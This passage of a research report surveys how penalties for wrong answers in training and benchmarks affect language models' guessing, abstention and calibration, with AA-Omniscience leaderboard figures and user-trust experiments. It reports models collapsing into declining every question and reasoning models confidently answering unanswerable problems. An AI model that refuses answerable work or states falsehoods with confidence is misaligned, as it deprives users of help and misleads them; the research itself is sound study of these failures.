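Successive versions of the same model provide better evidence against a fixed limit. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, the AUROC in Cacioli's survey rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer model could simply have known more, so Cacioli looked at 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly. On the rest, its average confidence was about eight points lower, so it had also become somewhat less overconfident about the errors it still made. Gemma's AUROC rose more, from 0.57 to 0.77 between versions 3 and 4. Version 4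 corrected 83% of version 3's confident errors but, unlike Opus 4.5, was hardly less confident about the rest. Opus stopped improving after 4.5, scoring 0.81 in version 4.6 and 0.79 in 4.7.

Some of the limit may also come from how developers train their models. Yona and colleagues report growing evidence that pretraining gives models well-calibrated signals, which later training degrades. Further training can also recover some discrimination. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used it to raise the AUROC of three small Qwen models to about 0.75.

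Taken literally, the conjecture is almost certainly right, because a model that has learned a widespread mistake may have no internal sign that it is wrong. But the loss of half the right answers comes from a simulation with one target and one pair of invented distributions, and it could change under other assumptions. Gemini 3 Pro, using a crude check, did much better than the simulation. The evidence is weakest on obscure facts, which the conjecture is mainly about, because most of the newer measurements use multiple-choice questions, mathematics or small models.

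## Does training with penalties for wrong answers reduce guessing?

Models have a partly reliable signal of when they are wrong, but stating a penalty in the question often does little to make them use it. A developer can instead build the penalty into training, so that the model loses reward for each wrong answer. In experiments on small models, this has greatly reduced guessing, though it has usually reduced the number of right answers too. Training one model to adjust to different penalties has proved much harder.

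### How a reward for right answers removes abstention

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses binary grading as its reward. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model reply to the same question several times and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. It then makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely.

Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The table shows each reply's reward and its distance from the group's average reward, with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

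| Reply | Reward without a penalty | Distance from average | Reward at L = 1 | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1 reply) | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Wrong (5 replies) | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" (2 replies) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |

Without a penalty, the algorithm discourages abstentions and errors equally. But the six attempts include the one correct reply, which it encourages, so attempting the question gains about 0.04 on average while abstaining loses 0.125. If none of the eight replies is right, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore never encourages abstention, and slightly discourages it on every question that the model sometimes gets right. Because the same parameters produce every reply, the habit of answering can spread to questions that the model can't answer.

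With a penalty, an abstention scores above average whenever the group's average is below zero. That happens when the model is right in less than L/(1 + L) of its attempts, which is the correctness threshold. This method doesn't require a confidence estimate from the model, because its repeated attempts show how likely it is to be right. If six of the eight replies were right, one was wrong and one was an abstention, the average at L = 1 would be 0.625, so training would discourage abstaining.

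### Abstention before and after reasoning training

For *AbstentionBench*, researchers at Meta gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 that the models should have declined to answer definitively. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average, and did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises.

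Both of those reasoning models learned largely by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The Tülu 3 models are better evidence, because their developers published a version from each stage of training. The first two stages mostly improved abstention, and the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made it worse.

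More time to reason didn't help either. When the researchers let the reasoning model s1.1 write up to eight times as much before answering, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of defective mathematics problems and fell on another. Its written reasoning often included doubts, but it still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that large reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

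Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the reward more directly by measuring the same models before and after training. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, rewarding only right answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three declined 1% or less.

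They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with defective ones, such as problems missing a key number, and rewarded the model for declining to answer those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until at least 30% of its training problems were defective.

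Shi and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training only on mathematics, declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they did not test it on factual questions that have answers, so a model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics would have done just as well. The models also earned no reward for declining a sound problem that was too hard, so the training taught them to spot defective questions but still favoured guessing on the rest.

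Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol got perfect results on the main set of Yang and Wang's engineering problems, which shows that skill at reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse at rejecting a defective problem.

### Taking off points for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to apply the error penalty L during training, through a three-way reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used L = 1 to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions from the CRAG collection. It also trained copies of the same models with a reward that treated abstentions as errors. Because the two versions of each model differed only in how the grader scored an abstention, this is the controlled comparison that the argument about benchmarks lacked.

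The table gives Llama's average results per hundred questions on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. In half of the tests, the model received documents that might contain the answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents, before training | 32 | 53 | 15 |
| Without documents, abstention scored as an error | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| Without documents, three-way reward | 31 | 21 | 49 |
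| With documents, before training | 38 | 54 | 8 |
| With documents, abstention scored as an error | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| With documents, three-way reward | 44 | 19 | 37 |

The grader's treatment of abstentions made a large difference. Without documents, the three-way reward led to about six fewer right answers and 43 fewer errors per hundred questions. With documents, it led to eight fewer right answers and 29 fewer errors. The three-way reward is better in both settings if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

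Most of the abstentions were also sensible. On difficult CRAG questions that almost no version of Llama could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the copy that lost points for abstaining answered nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining between −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, with the penalty for errors fixed at 1. As the threshold rose, the share of wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%, while right answers fell from 58% to 57% and then 51%. They recommend a reward of 0, but they judged all three models with a penalty of one point per error. With a penalty of three points, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score highest.

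In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty much more widely. They first trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With the penalty at L = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Its error rate was below 2%, compared with about 15% without a penalty.

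They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard competition mathematics. The table shows the results per hundred problems and the score at each of three penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | 0 | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 34 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

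Each model scores highest at the penalty it trained with. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed five errors per hundred problems and lost one right answer. Raising it to 10 removed only another three or four errors and lost 25 more right answers, or about seven for each error avoided. That trade is reasonable if an error really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, and wasteful otherwise.

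These figures may slightly overstate how well the models perform, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. They found a similar trade-off on medical questions, including a set that the models had not trained on.

When a model abstains, someone can put the question to a less cautious one. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious model first and moved to the next only when it abstained. On the mathematics problems, the full chain got 90% right and 10% wrong, with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. Without the model that had trained with no penalty, the chain got 89% right and 7% wrong, hardly better than the L = 1 model alone.

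### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues had the model answer every question and also rewarded it for stating its confidence honestly. Their reward, described earlier, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier score for the stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

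The table compares this model with a copy rewarded only for right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, confidence scored too | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
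| Six other datasets, before training | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets, reward for right answers only | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, confidence scored too | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Scoring the model's confidence as well as its answers made its stated percentages match its actual accuracy much more closely, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model was rewarded only for right answers, the percentages were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than from the extra reflection it encouraged. When Damani and colleagues merely told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

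This training doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, since the model was still wrong on 38% of the HotpotQA questions. It does make guesses modestly easier to recognise. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answer distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better than the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. On the six other datasets, the trained confidence was better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

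Stated confidence reduces errors only if someone withholds the answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with a model they trained on their mathematics problems using a similar reward. It matched their own method when errors carried no penalty but scored lower at every penalty above zero, especially the high ones. They argue that a model trained for one penalty has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether to answer, not estimate an accurate probability for every problem.

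### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program decide which answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They trained the model with their own scoring rule, which subtracts t points for every attempt and adds 1 point if the answer is correct, and stated the threshold t in each question. They used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in training, then tested the model at 65% and 85% on new questions from the trivia set used in training and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

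They compared this with two filters. One applied the threshold to the original model's P(True), adjusted using 500 questions with known answers. The other was a copy of the model, trained to judge answers. The table gives results per hundred questions, averaged over the two thresholds. The trained model in the table is the version that practised each question at all three thresholds.

| | Right, trivia | Wrong, trivia | Right, search queries | Wrong, search queries |
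|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Model trained by reinforcement | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter using the model's own judgment | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Filter trained to judge answers | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Reinforcement learning removed 28 errors per hundred trivia questions but also 24 right answers. The trained filter kept more right answers and let through fewer errors. It was clearly better than the simple filter on trivia, with an advantage in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning results varied so much from run to run that Terven and colleagues could not tell which of their training variants was best.

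The comparison isn't quite fair to reinforcement learning, because each run used only 504 questions, while the trained filter learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. The comparison is still useful for a developer with a small budget, since the filter also took less time to train. Earlier in the work, Terven and colleagues compared a penalty with a reward for right answers only, using three models and both kinds of question. The penalty always gave better scores at thresholds of 60% and 80%, but only one of the six results was better than silence.

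### Collapse into constant abstention

The most extreme failure is a model that learns to abstain on everything, which Mohamadi and colleagues saw when they trained on the logic puzzles at L = 20. Constant abstention scores 0, but the model trained at L = 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle when they judged it at L = 20, so training at L = 20 missed a policy that was much better even under this harsh penalty.

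GRPO makes such a collapse hard to escape. Early in training the model gets many puzzles wrong, so abstaining is its best option. Once every reply to a question is an abstention, all the replies score the same and give the algorithm no basis for changing the model, even if it could by now solve the puzzle. The model trained at L = 10 nearly collapsed in this way. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to 10% as it learned which ones it could solve.

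Training on examples of "I don't know" can have the same result. For comparison with their own method, Wei and colleagues found the questions that Llama never got right in 256 attempts and trained it to reply "I don't know" to them. On GSM8K, this model abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, compared with 83% for the original model. The model trained with the three-way reward kept its accuracy and made slightly fewer errors than the original. Moderate penalties seem to avoid collapse, at least when the model can solve a fair share of its training problems from the start.

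### Weak response to a requested threshold

A company that serves both film fans and pharmacists would want one model that adapts to the penalty it is given. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by stating a penalty between 0 and 10 with each mathematics problem. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model abstained only eight percentage points more often, compared with a 34-point difference between separate models trained on fixed penalties. It also did slightly worse than a model trained only on the average penalty of 3.6.

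Terven and colleagues found the same weakness. When they raised the requested threshold from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions their trained model answered fell by two percentage points, but it fell just as much in a control model whose reward ignored the threshold. One cause they identify is that when every reply in a group is an attempt, changing the threshold changes all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the differences between them intact. The model can therefore learn from the threshold only when it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on the same question.

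Moon used direct examples instead of rewards to train OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. The training used estimates of how likely the model's answers were to be right. At a threshold of 50%, the trained model answered 31% of the test questions. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it had not seen, but it answered only 17%. When trained on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

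A small change to the prompt could also undo the learned caution. At a threshold of 75%, Moon's first model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered over 93% when he added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The model trained on four thresholds failed in the same way. A second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better at a threshold of 75%, which it had not been trained on, and scored higher than it would have by answering nothing, though Moon trained it only once.

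This is the most consistent failure across experiments with different models, tasks and training methods. For now, the dependable ways to get a different level of caution are to train a separate model or to apply the threshold outside the model.

### New subjects and lost accuracy

Caution learned on one kind of question carries over unevenly to others. On the search queries, none of Terven and colleagues' methods scored higher than declining to answer every question, although the trained filter came close. When they had documents to consult, the models in *TruthRL* did well on two of the three question sets they had not trained on. On the third, MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, they still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Damani and colleagues' model still had a calibration error of 0.21 on new subjects and sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that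 contradicted each other. Training improved on the original model in each case, but not enough for users to rely on the result in an unfamiliar subject.

When a model's overall accuracy drops, it may be withholding answers it could still give, or it may have lost the ability to produce them. The models in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments seem mostly to have withheld answers, since they became more accurate on the questions they did answer. A developer can reverse this by lowering the penalty or by putting the question to a model that abstains less often.

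Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. It was the best calibrated of their mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without the examples and 48% before any training. The model had to answer every question, so declining to answer can't explain the drop. They suspect the model lost some of its general abilities. Moon, by contrast, found no loss of knowledge in his threshold-trained models when he told them to answer everything.

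### What developers disclose about larger models

The models in these studies have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For models of that size, there is strong evidence that penalties in training reduce guessing, because several teams have compared otherwise similar models trained with and without them. It is much less clear whether the leading companies use such penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the developers of frontier reasoning models use reinforcement learning but have not documented their reward functions.

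Companies' published test results don't settle whether penalties in training reduce guessing. Anthropic reports a score that deducts points for errors, but a company can report such a score without training on it. GPT-5-thinking-mini was much more cautious than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so OpenAI probably changed something in its methods. A penalty for errors could explain the difference, but so could examples of good abstentions or human raters who preferred honest replies.

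Results on small models may understate or overstate how well penalties work on frontier models. A larger model that is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones should lose fewer right answers under the same penalty. But a model that has already had long training with rewards only for right answers may almost never abstain, so training with a penalty would have few abstentions to reinforce.

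Penalising wrong answers also requires a grader that can recognise them, which is much harder for open conversation than for mathematics. Even short factual answers can be misgraded. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 replies that their automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording didn't match the reference answer, and judged 40 of them correct. They had chosen the sample deliberately, so this isn't the grader's overall error rate. But training a model with a harsh penalty and a grader like that would teach it to withhold correct answers.

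## What models do on a public test that penalises wrong answers

Companies rarely disclose whether they penalise wrong answers in training, but outsiders can test how often the finished models guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, has done this since November 2025 with a test called AA-Omniscience.

### How the test scores an answer

The original test had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Models have no search tool. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

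Another language model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. On a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply counts as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so "I'd guess 28.0, but I'm not sure" should count as wrong.

The main score is the index:

index = 100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

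The index runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly right answers add nothing. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so the error penalty L is 1 and the correctness threshold is 50%. The threshold is slightly lower when an answer might be partly right. For example, an answer with a 45% chance of being right, a 40% chance of being wrong and a 15% chance of being partly right raises the index on average.

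### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is easy to confuse with the share of all questions that the model got wrong, which is usually much smaller. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of those is about 37% of all questions. Its index is therefore 57 − 37 = 20.

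The rate can mislead when read without accuracy, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model gets a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, and a tiny model can't answer most of the test.

The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% when the test came out, so it got about 22 questions in a hundred wrong. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, gets only about 12 in a hundred wrong, but its rate is about 57%, more than twice Haiku's, because it gets 79 right and the rate is calculated over only the remaining 21.

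### From an index of 4.8 to 67

At launch, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, and Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5, at its high effort setting (which lets a model reason for longer), was slightly more accurate than Opus, at 39% against 36%. But its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions, and its index was about −10.

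Two days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place despite a hallucination rate of 88%. Its index was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best. It almost always guessed rather than declining to answer, but it answered enough more questions correctly than Opus to lead.

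Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and index determine the third, apart from rounding. Some figures in the table are calculated this way because the published results omit them. The table shows the leading model at each date except September 2026, when it shows Claude Fable 5.1, which was one point behind GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Index |
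|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54 | 41 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 |

The last two rows come from a revised test, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that most models had learned to answer. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but models scored an average of two points lower on the new one, so the revision can't explain the rise.

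The record index rose almost entirely because models answer more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors than Opus 4.1 did mainly because it can answer more of the questions. It guesses on a slightly larger share of the questions it can't answer. Fable's index would be about 69 rather than 67 if it had Opus 4.1's hallucination rate, and Opus 4.1's index would have been about zero with Fable's rate.

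However, some developers have improved their models by having them guess less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had a hallucination rate 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. On a March version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the newer model's accuracy was 55% and the older one's was 56%. The newer model therefore made about 16 fewer errors per hundred questions and gave only one fewer right answer. They are different models, so the change may not be due only to a different policy on guessing, but the newer model avoided far more errors for each right answer lost than most of the training experiments did.

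OpenAI made a similar change in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. Astra's exact accuracy at that setting makes little difference to the comparison. If it was 60%, the index rose by about 24 points, four from more right answers and 20 from fewer wrong ones. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the model abstaining more. The hallucination rate has not fallen further in OpenAI's later models. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55% on the revised test.

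### How much today's leading models guess

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Where a model's accuracy or index score is missing, its ranking still allows a rough estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable 5.2's, so it must have been above Opus 5.5's 65%. Carbon took first place on the test a day after Opus 5.5 had led with 48, so Carbon scored above 48. Argon was behind Opus at that point, so it scored below 48. By December, Fable 5.2 held the top three places on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at different effort settings, with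 scores of 67, 65 and 64, so no other model on the leaderboard scored above 64.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong per 100 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 65–77% | 14–20 | 45–63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | about 57% | 79% | 12 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | about 65% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 53–68% | 4–5 | 48–64 |
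| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | at most 50% | 2–4 | at most 48 |

All five models were instructed to prefer abstaining to being wrong, and they are close in general ability, so technical limits are unlikely to explain such a large spread. How much a leading model guesses seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, though we can't tell from these results which training method made the difference.

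A model can have a high rate without guessing recklessly. About 87% of Fable 5.2's clearly right or wrong answers are right, so each of its answers could have had a better than even chance of being right. In that case, it did what the index rewards, and its 12 errors were reasonable attempts. But GPT-5 at launch gave more wrong answers than right ones, so many of its answers must have had less than an even chance.

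The models that guess least do appear to have less knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy gives no credit for right answers a model could have given but withheld. Haiku 4.5 had both a low rate and low accuracy at launch, and Argon has the lowest rate and the lowest accuracy in the table. Out of every 100 questions, Argon withheld an answer or answered only partly on about 48. To match Opus 5.5's accuracy, it would have to get about 15 of those right, or roughly 30%. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about one in ten of its extra answers was right. Argon's guesses might be better than that, but probably not good enough to close the whole gap. Running the test on Argon again with an instruction to guess would settle the question.

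Carbon makes fewer than a third as many errors as Opus 5.5, though its accuracy might be as high or as much as 12 points lower. A model can evidently answer many questions correctly and still decline most of those it can't. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so longer reasoning seems to have led it to attempt more questions that it then got wrong.

Which of these models scores best depends on the penalty. Fable 5.2 scores highest at a penalty of 1 point (L = 1), and its lead is larger if errors carry no penalty. But each extra point of penalty lowers its score by 12 points and Carbon's by only four or five. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty reaches between 1.4 and 3.8 points, depending on Carbon's true accuracy. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon would still be above zero. These comparisons assume that neither model changes its behaviour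 when the penalty changes. The test questions were also chosen to be difficult, and all of these models would make fewer errors on everyday ones.

### Have other tests adopted penalties?

Since January 2026, AA-Omniscience has been part of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists often use to compare models. The index is an average of several tests. AA-Omniscience has a weight of 15% in the current version, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate.

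Splitting the weight in this way creates an odd incentive. Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions in a hundred right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other nine. It therefore contributes

10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04

points to the average. Suppose it now gives a right answer to one of the questions it had declined. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but the same 12 errors are now a share of 20 questions instead of 21, and it contributes

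10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00

The extra right answer has lowered the score. This happens whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions that the model doesn't get right. Below that point an extra answer can pay, but the threshold depends on the model. For accuracy A and hallucination rate H, both as fractions, it is approximately

t = 1/(1 + 2(1 − A) − H)

which gives about 56% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 84% for Claude Opus 5.5. The index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones has none of these problems, because its threshold is about 50% for every model. Using it directly in the average would be an easy repair.

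According to the methodology Artificial Analysis publishes, none of the other eight tests in the Intelligence Index yet scores a failed attempt lower than giving up. In HLE-Diamond, the 2026 revision of Humanity's Last Exam, models must state their confidence, but the main score counts only right answers. The coding tests mostly check whether the model's work passes. In AutomationBench-AA, where agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software, an agent that breaks a safeguard gets zero, the same as one that achieves nothing.

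There is a decent argument for letting models guess on some tasks. In its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis held that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as coding new features. This supports guessing in coding, where a programmer can run the code to check it. The argument doesn't cover the knowledge questions in HLE-Diamond, where a user could easily mistake a wrong answer for a fact.

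Artificial Analysis's version of a legal test by the AI company Harvey now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Neither test is part of the company's Intelligence Index. The complaint that nine of ten major benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" has led to one well-known exception and a few smaller ones, but not to a general change in scoring.

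Developers' own reporting is harder to compare. Anthropic has published a net score that deducts a point for each error. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders can't run on a competitor's model. Fortune also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticising the accompanying technical document for not always explaining its evaluations properly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has section headings for professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none for factual reliability.

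Fortune also quotes a notice in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum can greatly affect a measure of guessing. Carbon's rate nearly tripled between medium and high effort, so a company that reported its best result on each test could show the accuracy of one effort setting beside the caution of another, although no user would get both at once.

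## What errors and hedges do to people's trust

A test like AA-Omniscience can set any penalty for a wrong answer, but the harm a wrong answer does depends on how people use it. Yona and colleagues claim in their paper's title that hallucinations undermine trust. If they are right, an error that people notice does further harm by making them doubt the model's later answers. If people don't notice errors, or would rather have a wrong answer than none, they keep trusting the model and acting on falsehoods.

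*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, defines trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, and reliance as a choice about how to behave. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer because a deadline is close. Reliance is well placed when people act on the right answers and not on the wrong ones. The claim that errors erode trust is about the attitude, but well-placed reliance matters more to the person asking. Losing trust makes reliance better placed only if people mainly come to doubt the wrong answers.

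### Trust after five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. One group saw informative confidence figures throughout. Another saw informative figures for ten questions, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then informative figures again for the last 45 questions.

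The group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the other group. Another experiment varied the number of mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
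| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on people's bets. After five mistakes, people's judgments about which answers to believe had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but they were still reluctant to bet on them. They won about a quarter less than people who saw no confident mistakes.

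The group with informative confidence figures also saw the simulated system get about 18 of the 60 questions (30%) wrong. But the system gave those answers low confidence, and this group's bets rose as the game went on. Errors that came with a warning therefore didn't erode trust, which supports Yona and colleagues' view that a properly hedged error does less damage. Unnecessary warnings (five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence) lowered bets less than confident mistakes did, but they cut winnings per question from 5.2 cents to 4.2, almost as much as confident mistakes did (to 4.0).

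Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the system made its confident mistakes only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell in both, to an average of 5.0 cents in the affected subject and 5.4 cents in the other.

Players in the game learned the truth after every answer, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an obscure birthday may never find out whether the answer was right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), an older experiment that also gave people feedback, found that trust in a prediction system dropped after an error that hurt the user but grew over time as people watched the system perform well.

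### Errors that people don't notice

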